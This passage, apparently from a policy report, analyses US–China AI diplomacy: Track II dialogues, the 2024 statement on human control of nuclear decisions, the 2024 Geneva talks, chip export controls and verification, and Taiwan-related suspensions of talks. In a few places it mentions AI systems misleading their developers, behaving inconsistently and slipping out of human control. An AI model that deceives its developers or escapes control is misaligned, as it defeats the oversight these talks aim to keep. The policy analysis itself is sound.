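They also define an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can happen in two ways. A fault in a military system may set off a chain reaction that governments can't stop quickly. Governments may also lose control of a crisis while every machine is working as designed, if they use AI in such a way that they no longer know which of their own moves will escalate the conflict.

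The dialogue began with weapons, but its agenda would now suit IDAIS. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that participants in the 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. The main subjects in Munich the following February were loss of control, risk tiers and non-state misuse, according to CISS (2026). Participants also discussed nuclear and biological security.

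The experts could discuss losing control of AI without agreeing on how powerful it will become. At the Brookings panel, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas. Xiao replied that Chinese experts debate this fiercely. Schneider thought the more important question was when leaders would come to believe a machine was good enough to make strategic decisions for them. Leaders could hand over such decisions too early even if Lu is right about the technology.

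### The nuclear statement

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This narrow wording covers the decision but not the information on which a leader bases it. If an AI system wrongly detected an attack and a president had minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision.

Chinese experts who support the statement know this. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University points out that armies embed AI at many points in complex systems, so governments have to manage much more than who makes the final decision to use a weapon.

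Colin Kahl, who leads the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, linked the statement to the dialogue's work. He told the January 2025 panel that the experts had found they agreed on the principle, and that he was proud the two presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, went further and said that progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

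The dates fit Kahl's account better than Forrest's. Brookings published its article about the dialogue on 5 April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting, and the article already listed human control of nuclear decisions as something the experts agreed on. The glossary came out in August, and the American version has no entry on nuclear decisions.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) explain the statement differently in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary also published by Brookings. They write that each government thought the restraint was a good idea for its own reasons, and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. The governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander do not describe how these negotiations worked, but their explanation fits the result, which did not require either country to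 give up a weapon.

If they are right, the experts did not persuade either government to keep people in charge. The experts may still have helped, because a government can favor a policy without knowing whether its rival would publicly support it, and officials are reluctant to have their president propose something the other side might reject. An American participant in the Thailand talks made a similar argument to DefenseScoop about the leaders' summit of November 2023. The participant thought AI would probably not have been among the summit's results without Track II talks, because somebody first had to make officials comfortable with recommending it.

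Both teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had ways to reach officials. Kahl was Biden's under secretary of defense for policy before he led the American team, and CISS does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. But these connections do not prove that the principle reached either government through the dialogue, and neither Kahl nor Forrest named an official who got it there. The evidence supports the modest claim that the experts tested the principle early and made it safer to propose.

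The statement also needed less trust than the cyber agreement of 2015. If each country wants to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons anyway, it loses little when it cannot check whether the other does the same. Kahl has since suggested adding a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That would be a harder promise because it would restrict something a military might want to do in a war, and violations could be difficult to detect.

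### Forums that leave military AI out

Most well-known forums on AI safety do not focus on military AI. IDAIS has not treated it as a separate topic. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which China attended, concentrated on the misuse of the most advanced models and on losing control of them. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, covers general-purpose AI. As Xiao summarizes it in her reply to Sisson, it divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, none of which is specifically military.

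The technology partly explains this scope. The software that guides a missile does one narrow job, so a report on general-purpose AI has no particular reason to cover it. States can also discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, which received the Chinese paper that CISS quotes. A government that refuses to discuss its armed forces can still send people to a summit on civilian models. Organizers may also share Guest and colleagues' worry that military subjects make participants think about winning.

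MacCarthy and Schonander want the new government talks to be similarly narrow. The talks would begin with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and serious reliability failures, because experts can treat these as technical problems. They say the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 focused on military uses and turned into an argument about politics and trade.

Chinese experts disagree about whether official talks should go further. Sun thinks the two governments should build on the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". He argues that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness, and that neither country trusts the other or has a good way to verify what the other is doing. He would start with Track II talks for harder questions, such as which other strategic weapons should stay under human control.

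Qi wants military AI to become a core subject of security talks between the two governments, on a par with nuclear weapons. He proposes an incident channel through which each side would report when an incident happened, what it affected, how sure it is about who caused it, whether the evidence might be fake, and what it has done to stop the problem from spreading. The officials on the line would not try to settle who was to blame. These reports would reveal fairly little about a weapon, so the channel may avoid some of the difficulties that worry Sun.

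### What exclusion misses

Organizers who exclude military AI have to separate it from civilian AI, even though the same technology can serve both purposes. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software with military uses, such as a hacking tool, may be present in both civilian and military networks. Even among military equipment, it is extremely hard to tell from outside whether a particular drone or satellite uses AI. Experts who discuss how a model misleads its developers but ignore military use of the same model leave out a setting in which that failure could kill people.

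A crisis may also start with a military system. Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases. In the game DefenseScoop described, an algorithm makes an error (initiation), the weapon fires (action), the pilot dies (effect), and the pilot's government decides what to do (response). A forum on the safety of civilian models might help prevent the error, but it would not prepare anyone for the response, when a government has to decide whether to retaliate and may use AI systems that can also fail.

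Xiao warns in the CISS collection that governments may increasingly mistake a malfunction for an attack as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. Qi adds that AI can shorten the time available for a decision. A government would then have less time to investigate whether an apparent attack was a malfunction.

When Fu and Allen published their essays, most AI-enabled weapons were still immature. Allen argued that waiting would make limits harder to agree on, because armies would have built AI into their plans, spent heavily on the systems and would not want to give them up. He compared this with cybersecurity, which countries began to debate seriously only after the world had built its networks and people had started to exploit them.

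Organizers who put military AI on the agenda still have to decide which part of it to discuss first. Sisson considers ranking possible crises by probability multiplied by seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. She also considers counting the scenarios in which each kind of system could cause a crisis, or starting with the systems closest to use. She finds no reason to trust one method more than another. Sun would start with the systems closest to use while watching for new ones that arrive sooner than expected.

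### Secrecy and suspicion

Near the end of the Brookings panel, a journalist asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI compared. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military, and that the United States had published policies on the subject but she was still waiting for public statements from China. The dialogue had been meeting for more than five years by then. Its private sessions had presumably been more informative, but the participants who know most about current weapons are often the least free to discuss them.

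Military subjects narrow the choice of participants because serving officers are bound by secrecy, and a young researcher from an AI company may know little about how an army makes decisions. Both teams relied heavily on former officials and security scholars. Such people can talk to their old colleagues in government, but they may know less about the newest models. Kahl has suggested that the two countries exchange the principles and written procedures they use to test military AI, but not the code. That would suit former officials better than a discussion of how a particular weapon works.

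Participants also have to assume that someone is spying on them. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop expected every meeting to include somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted to pass on information and an intelligence report would deliver it faster. This attitude is sensible when the message is that a weapon needs better tests, but it does not protect participants who reveal more than they intended.

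Kahl sees a similar difficulty for governments, since the openness that would make an agreement credible could also help spies. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in a July 2026 Brookings podcast that Track II talks give governments "total deniability" about what the experts conclude, so they can let an idea circulate without endorsing it.

Discussions about weapons can also become unpleasant. The former official recalled that in one exchange about acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans objected to a 25 percent risk of an accident, the Chinese official asked whether the result would be one dead American. He may have been joking. The remark caused an argument, but the series continued.

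Disputes outside their chosen agenda have also affected the Brookings and Tsinghua teams. The conveners have not reported export controls as a main subject of the talks, but Xiao told the 2025 panel that meetings became more difficult when new sanctions came out.

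## Export controls: the 2024 Geneva meeting and the attempts since

New sanctions made the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings harder, but the two teams carried on with their own subjects. Officials found this more difficult when the American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans had announced that they would not negotiate over export controls, but the Chinese delegation brought them up, and by the Americans' account the two sides soon discussed little else.

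### What each side planned

American officials briefed reporters on the Friday before the meeting. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), one official described the scope as "risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, and expected an exchange of views rather than any particular result. The delegates would also discuss AI's possible roles in military and national security matters. The official ruled out joint research and said "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies included the limits on chip sales to China, which Washington had revised several times in 18 months.

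Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reports that a US official, asked whether nuclear weapons would come first, promised only "a discussion of the full range of risks". The Americans brought a grievance of their own to the talks. The official complained that China's use of AI often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and wanted to tell Beijing so.

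China's foreign ministry announced a looser agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which let either side raise any subject. The Americans had refused to negotiate about chips but had not barred discussion of them, so Chinese delegates were free to protest against the export controls.

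Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. It included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so the Chinese could raise their complaints directly with the officials responsible. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs considered it significant that the ministry had not put its arms control department in charge.

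### Five accounts of the meeting

Both governments published summaries. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive" and did not mention chips. China's summary appears in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

Three American accounts followed in 2026, as the governments prepared to try again. The Los Angeles Times spoke to four people who had attended. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) is a commentary for Carnegie, and MacCarthy and Schonander wrote another for Brookings.

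| Account | American concerns | Chinese concerns |
|---|---|---|
| White House | AI safety and risk management; misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | Not described |
| CGTN | Not described separately | A leading role for the United Nations; American "restrictions and repression" |
| Los Angeles Times | Runaway AI | Export controls |
| Singer | The most extreme risks | Getting export controls lifted |
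| MacCarthy and Schonander | Military applications | Politics and trade |

The accounts agree fairly well about China but not about the United States. According to the press briefing, the American plan covered both advanced systems and military uses, and each later writer may have remembered only one of these, which would explain some of the disagreement. MacCarthy and Schonander's claim that the meeting "focused on AI military applications" is still hard to believe, because neither government mentioned military uses in its summary, and the people who spoke to the Los Angeles Times remembered that the Chinese had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Extreme risk was probably the main American subject, with military uses also on the list.

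The newspaper has the best evidence because its sources attended the meeting, but the only one it names, Daniel Remler, worked for the State Department. A Chinese delegate might recall that the Americans started the quarrel by accusing China of misusing AI. Watson did not explain the accusation, but according to Geopolitechs it likely referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, which also have little to do with runaway AI.

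Singer and the Brookings piece both blame mismatched delegations, saying the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent foreign policy people. This is only partly right, because China's internet regulator and technical ministries also took part, according to the Foreign Ministry announcement that Geopolitechs translated. But the Chinese diplomats were in charge, and they presumably had instructions to protest about chips.

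It is also unclear how much lasting damage the argument did. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons six months later. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he then urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned within a week of the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Although export controls spoiled the Geneva meeting, the change of government in Washington better explains why two years passed without another.

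### A trap or a bargaining chip

Sullivan thinks Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Suppose both governments promised not to train models above the same computing limit until better tests existed. If American companies had already trained models above that limit and Chinese companies had not, the promise would preserve the American lead while export controls continued to widen the gap in chips. A Chinese official who could not mention the controls could not explain what was wrong with the offer.

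Current and former American officials have encouraged this suspicion in public interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead, according to the news site Domino Theory. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, argued that a larger lead would let the United States write the AI regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

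The dispute has also spread from chips to models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown security holes in software. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and the company refused. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in June the US government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable but limited the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. Alarm about Mythos had brought the two governments back to talks, so Chinese experts would be discussing the dangers of a model they were not allowed to try. MacCarthy and Schonander favor keeping both chips and access to American models off the agenda.

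Washington has the opposite worry, that if it is willing to negotiate over chips, China will demand concessions in return for safety measures. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind, and gives China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber talks under Obama as cases that Washington came to regret. If China could get chips by agreeing to test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons, it would have a reason to delay the tests until it was offered something in return, even though the tests would protect Chinese people too. The United States might then have to make further concessions to keep the tests going.

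MacCarthy and Schonander propose what Matt Sheehan calls "parallel" work. Each government would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and would adopt whatever it found useful in the other's methods. Neither would make its own measures conditional on the other's. This deals with the American worry, because there is nothing to bargain over, and eases the Chinese one, because China need not accept any limit. But parallel work cannot produce measures that a government would take only if its rival did too, such as slowing its companies down. This matters because fear of falling behind is one of the main reasons developers cut corners.

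### Chips for safety

The most direct alternative is a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer says the idea "ought to be rejected in 2026, just as it was rejected in 2024".

Domino Theory reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States should be willing to compromise on the controls. He calls them "an act of aggression" and points out that they did not stop China from creating powerful AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. The American half of such a deal would be easy to verify, since anyone can see whether the chips arrive.

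China's half would be much harder to check, because it might consist of tests inside companies or a promise not to release certain models. China could also abandon its safety measures after the chips had arrived, and the United States could not take the chips back. The United States could reduce this risk by sending the chips in batches, each after an inspection, but only if the two governments had already agreed on inspections.

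Singer thinks the United States no longer needs to make concessions, because China has begun to invest in safety for its own reasons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Anthropic argues that more chips for China would make things worse, because if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out their products and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. Paul Triolo, a consultant, replies that the company never explains how cooperation on safety would survive the tighter controls it wants.

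Much of this depends on how badly China wants the chips. If the controls failed, as Mallaby argues, the United States could give them up more easily, but Beijing would probably not concede much to have them lifted. Remler believes the controls do hurt China, and told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of its top AI laboratories complain openly about their lack of computing power. If he is right, the United States could ask for large concessions, but it would also be giving its rival the computing power it lacks.

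The American government has meanwhile sold some of its leverage. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that companies such as Nvidia could sell high-end chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Fudan University's researchers cite a report that the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. By late May 2026 Nvidia had delivered none. Beijing disliked the revenue share and the requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing, and wanted to support its own chipmakers. Since Beijing hesitates to buy these chips at all, it is unlikely to make large safety promises to get them. It might do so for more advanced chips, which Washington has not offered.

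### A dialogue that put chips on the agenda

Unofficial talks have handled export controls with less trouble. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth meeting of their Track II dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association and the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits.

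The two sides began by admitting that restrictions had hurt both countries. The Americans acknowledged that Chinese controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, were affecting American chipmakers and arms manufacturers. The Chinese acknowledged that such measures could cost China market share. Both expected American limits on advanced AI chips to continue, and asked for them to be narrower:

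- The governments should classify goods as civilian or military, define national security narrowly, and approve civilian goods faster.
- They should replace broad restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with case-by-case permits for uses that do not affect national security.
- A joint technical body should clarify what counts as a security reason for refusing an export license, and work out how companies can get off the control lists.

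The weak point is that civilian and military uses are hard to separate. The same chip can train a model to read hospital scans or to find targets, so the government would have to classify the buyer or the use instead of the chip. The American official who briefed reporters before Geneva had complained about this mixture of civilian and military AI in China. A Chinese company could promise to use its chips only for medicine, but the United States would need some way to check.

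The same document also includes several recommendations on AI safety. The participants called for official talks on ways of testing models that would work in both countries, and an agreement that neither country would launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers. They also recommended a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts, "not subject to bilateral pressures". So although they had discussed chips and safety in the same meeting, they wanted to shield the most serious safety topic from disputes like the one over chips.

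Some later policy resembles what the participants asked for. Permits for particular buyers replaced a ban on H200 sales, and in May 2026 the governments agreed to resume official AI talks. But FDD notes that reported discussions had preceded the chip deal, Nvidia wanted the sales anyway, and many other people were calling for AI talks. The document may not even have come first. It is dated October but mentions the levy on H200 sales that Trump announced in December, so somebody evidently revised it after the meeting. The joint body on licensing would be a clearer sign of influence, but the press has not reported it among the results of the 2026 summits, and Washington made the next big change to the controls alone.

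### Keeping chips in a separate channel

Most of the Americans who want official AI talks would leave chips to the economic negotiators, but the leaders have been vague about where chips belong. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the US trade representative said chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". According to the Fudan researchers, Trump first said the issue "didn't come up", then said it did and that "something could happen on that".

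A harder test came on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, when the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Earlier controls had mainly restricted the sale of chips, so a Chinese developer could still use them over the internet in a data center in Malaysia, for example. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the leaders' meeting.

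Suppliers must now get a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing capacity. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Linked data centers count together, so a Chinese company that rented 200 such chips at each of two linked sites would be over the limit. The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

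China objected at once. Its Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", which is close to the complaint Xi made in July under the heading of AI security.

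The leaders nevertheless met for an hour, and China's summary called for more coordination on AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* pointed out that the summary left out the chip restrictions. The Chinese had used the AI meeting in Geneva to protest about chips, but for Shenzhen they protested beforehand, through other ministries, and kept the subject out of their account of the AI discussion.

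This is the best evidence so far that AI safety talks can be kept separate from export controls. China might accept that separation now because it has other ways to retaliate. Chinese participants in the digital economy dialogue described the rare earth controls as a response to American chip controls, and if China can respond with its own export controls, it has less need to hold up talks on AI safety. Chinese leaders have also taken the risks more seriously since 2024.

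But presidents have reason to be polite at a summit, and Xi was the host. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the silence on chips was unsurprising because Beijing was emphasizing the broad direction of the relationship. The officials who work out the details may be less restrained. China also has time to change its mind. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, and the affected data centers have 90 days, until about mid-February, to get their licenses.

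The two channels also share people. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the economic negotiations with China and also represented the United States in planning the new AI dialogue, according to the Fudan researchers. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that he pushed the rule through. A Chinese official who hears an AI safety proposal from Bessent's staff is likely to have the export rule in mind. Having one person in charge of both could prevent accidental clashes, but the clash between the rule and the dialogue was either deliberate or considered acceptable.

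Domestic politics may have decided the date. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in Biden's White House, blamed the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before. If Doshi is right, organizers of AI talks cannot plan around new chip rules, because the governments may not know when the next rule is coming.

### How verification brings chips back

Even if diplomats never mention export controls, technical experts will run into them when they discuss how to verify an agreement. Suppose the two governments promised to report every training run above a certain size. To check the reports, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other's developers could use, including chips they rent abroad.

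A Chinese company that had quietly rented 1,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia would then have to choose between declaring them, which would comply with the safety agreement but show Washington exactly where to enforce the November rule, and hiding them, which would undermine the agreement. Honest reporting would be safe only if the United States promised not to use the declarations against the companies that made them. That promise would relax export controls in return for a safety measure, which would amount to a small chips-for-safety deal even if the negotiators had ruled one out.

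Enforcement of American export controls already produces much of the information a verifier would want. Exporters are expected under the November rule to keep records of how data centers check their customers, including for Chinese ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The owner of a foreign data center may also need permission if it later starts renting existing chips to Chinese companies. An inspector checking a safety agreement would ask nearly the same questions about who is using how much computing power, so Chinese officials would have good reason to wonder whether their answers were being used to verify the agreement or to enforce export controls.

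Monitoring devices inside the chips would not solve this. The Fudan researchers say that American testing of the H200s before export has already increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and a device added for safety would arouse the same fears. It would also leave out chips designed in China, which made up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in the Chinese market in 2025. To monitor those, the United States would need help from Chinese chipmakers it is trying to hold back.

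Discussing safety research can also bring up export controls. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that some shared knowledge could help developers build systems that are more efficient but no safer, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who lack chips. A method that halves the computing power a model needs would help them as much as doubling their chips. Better control over AI systems might also lead people to take more risks. RAND recalls that American officials declined to give Pakistan devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear launches because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

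The Carnegie Endowment would accept some of this risk. It argues that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. The comparison is sensible, though nobody can yet measure safety in percentages, and export control officials may give more weight to the gain in capability. Someone therefore has to consult those officials before the safety experts meet, or the experts may learn partway through the talks that a topic they were permitted to discuss requires an export license.

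## Taiwan: the talks suspended in 2022 and 2024

Unlike export controls, which can come up when experts discuss AI itself, a dispute over Taiwan can stop talks even when Taiwan is not on the agenda. In August 2022 China broke off eight kinds of talks and cooperation with the United States because an American politician had visited the island. In July 2024 it put off nuclear arms-control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Neither decision concerned AI, but several of the subjects China dropped, such as climate change, had as little to do with Taiwan as AI safety does.

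### August 2022

On 5 August 2022, China announced its response to the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists the eight items in the table below. China cancelled the first three, all of them military talks, and suspended the other five.

| What China stopped | When it returned |
|---|---|
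| Talks between theater commanders, who run military operations in a region | Phone call in September 2024, meeting in August 2026 |
| Defense policy coordination talks | January 2024 |
| Maritime safety meetings | April 2024 |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Under way by November 2026 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Unclear |
| Work against transnational crime | Joint work on phone and online fraud by November 2026 |
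| Counternarcotics | Presidents agreed to resume it in November 2023 |
| Climate talks | November 2022, when Biden and Xi met in Bali |

The military talks did not resume for well over a year. According to the Pentagon (2024), Biden secured Xi's agreement to resume them when the two met at their November 2023 summit, and the defense policy talks restarted in January 2024. The officers and officials who normally attended these meetings could not have restarted them without the presidents.

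Meanwhile, American officials accused Chinese forces of dangerous intercepts of US aircraft, and Breaking Defense reported fears in Washington of a miscalculation. Kimmel recalls that in 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way.

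Pelosi's visit only partly explains this silence. A year before the visit, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed that Beijing had resumed talks on diplomacy, climate and trade but seemed reluctant to reopen crisis channels. The two countries had once held the defense policy talks every year, but the last round before the visit was in September 2021. China therefore cancelled some talks that were already faltering and others, such as those on climate, that were working.

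### July 2024

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023, and Washington wanted another round. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would "hold off discussion" of another round because of arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) counted four packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. The last, in June, consisted of drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target.

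Lin said talks could continue if the United States respected China's "core interests" and created the necessary conditions. The State Department replied that linking arms control to arms sales made an arms race more likely.

The arms sales may have been a convenient reason for China to suspend the nuclear talks rather than the main one. Washington had approved two of the four packages before the governments' AI meeting in Geneva, and China attended that meeting anyway. China also had other reasons to avoid nuclear talks. It had traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia made deep cuts in their arsenals, and Kimmel thinks China is racing to match them instead of negotiating with a smaller arsenal. Meanwhile, China continued the military talks that had just resumed. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) reported a call with a Chinese theater commander that September,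 followed by another round of defense policy talks.

Biden and Xi still made their nuclear statement that November, despite the suspension. Apparently, the two sides could address a nuclear topic as part of the AI discussion while arms-control talks were suspended, but organizers can't assume that relabeling a harder topic would also work.

Nuclear contacts have since resumed informally. In February 2026 an American official announced a meeting with a Chinese delegation in Geneva, according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that officials from the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty also met in New York in October. Meeting as a group of five presumably lets China talk to the United States without seeming to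 reward it.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still dates the last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control to November 2023, so it evidently does not count the quieter contacts as a resumption.

### Events outside the room

Excluding Taiwan from the agenda avoids an argument between the participants, but it does not protect their talks from events elsewhere. Climate negotiators could not have prevented Pelosi's trip, even by promising to keep Taiwan off their agenda.

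Tension over Taiwan does not always stop talks. In April 2025 American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai to discuss maritime safety, and The Japan Times (2025) noted that the meeting overlapped with large Chinese military drills around the island. China had chosen to hold those drills, whereas in 2022 and 2024 it was protesting American actions. American visits and arms sales to Taiwan are therefore particularly important warning signs for an organizer.

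China also seems to suspend talks that Washington wants. The Biden administration cared about climate change, crisis communication and nuclear arms control, so losing talks on them hurt. The same reasoning suggests that suspending AI safety talks is a more effective protest when Americans value them more. Trump values them less than some of his predecessor's officials did. After the September 2026 summit he said the United States was ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Beijing would gain little by suspending talks he could do without, but it might be more likely to suspend them under a president who cared more about AI safety.

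The two governments also disagree about what talks are for. In July 2026 a Pentagon official said he wanted military communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". To Americans who think this way, a hotline is most valuable when relations are bad. Lin treated dialogue as dependent on good relations. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reported that at the Shenzhen summit in November, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety and warned him of setbacks if the United States mishandled Taiwan. Xi did not threaten the AI talks specifically, but the suspensions in 2022 and 2024 had already shown that a dispute over Taiwan could halt talks.

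Track II talks have some protection because the 2022 list covered only government activities. But their Chinese participants work at institutions that follow official policy, and could find it harder to travel or speak during a crisis. Track 1.5 talks are more exposed because ministries can keep their officials at home.

### Why organizers still leave Taiwan out

Beijing regards Taiwan as an internal matter, so Chinese scientists who discussed with foreigners how to manage a war over it could get into trouble at home. They would most likely repeat the official position instead. The Americans would then have to respond, and the meeting would turn from model testing to sovereignty, which AI experts know little about and have no authority to negotiate.

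They could not easily agree on a written conclusion either. After the Shenzhen summit, China reported that Trump had said the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* explains that Beijing wants the stronger word "opposes", and that the account came from China alone, not from a joint text. Few American participants would sign a document that called the island "China's Taiwan region", as the Chinese list of 2022 does. Discussing Taiwan would not have prevented the suspensions in 2022 or 2024, so organizers give up little protection by excluding it.

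They do give up a chance to prepare for an accident with military AI near Taiwan, one of the most likely places for one because Chinese and American forces operate close together there.

An accident could also involve Taiwan's own forces. Suppose a software error causes a Chinese drone to sink a Taiwanese coast guard ship. Washington would want to hear at once that it was an accident, but Beijing might not report it through an incident channel because it does not consider Taiwan a foreign country. Talks that cover only accidents between Chinese and American forces would leave out this problem.

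Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely at one company, TSMC, so a blockade could interrupt AI development in many countries. TSMC's factories would be a convenient place to count chips if governments ever agreed to limit computing power. But Taiwan's government might have to approve the release of the factories' records, and Beijing would object to giving that government a part in an international agreement.

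### Discussing Taiwan without naming it

A generic scenario keeps the dangerous features of a crisis but leaves out the countries' names. For example, during a naval exercise in a crowded strait, one of Country A's unmanned boats mistakes a ferry for a warship and fires. Country B has promised to protect the ferry's owners and has ships nearby. The players must decide what A should tell B in the first hour, what evidence would show that the boat had malfunctioned, and whether A should recall its other boats. Everyone would think of Taiwan, but a Chinese participant could truthfully report that the discussion was about unmanned boats.

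The Brookings–Tsinghua teams and the group that played the "Green-Land" game both used generic scenarios, but neither is known to have set one around a disputed island. The ferry's owners make the scenario more realistic than a clash between two air forces, because they have their own interests and may not do what B wants. But if a designer adds enough such details, the scenario will clearly describe Taiwan, and the Chinese participants may object just as they would if it were named.

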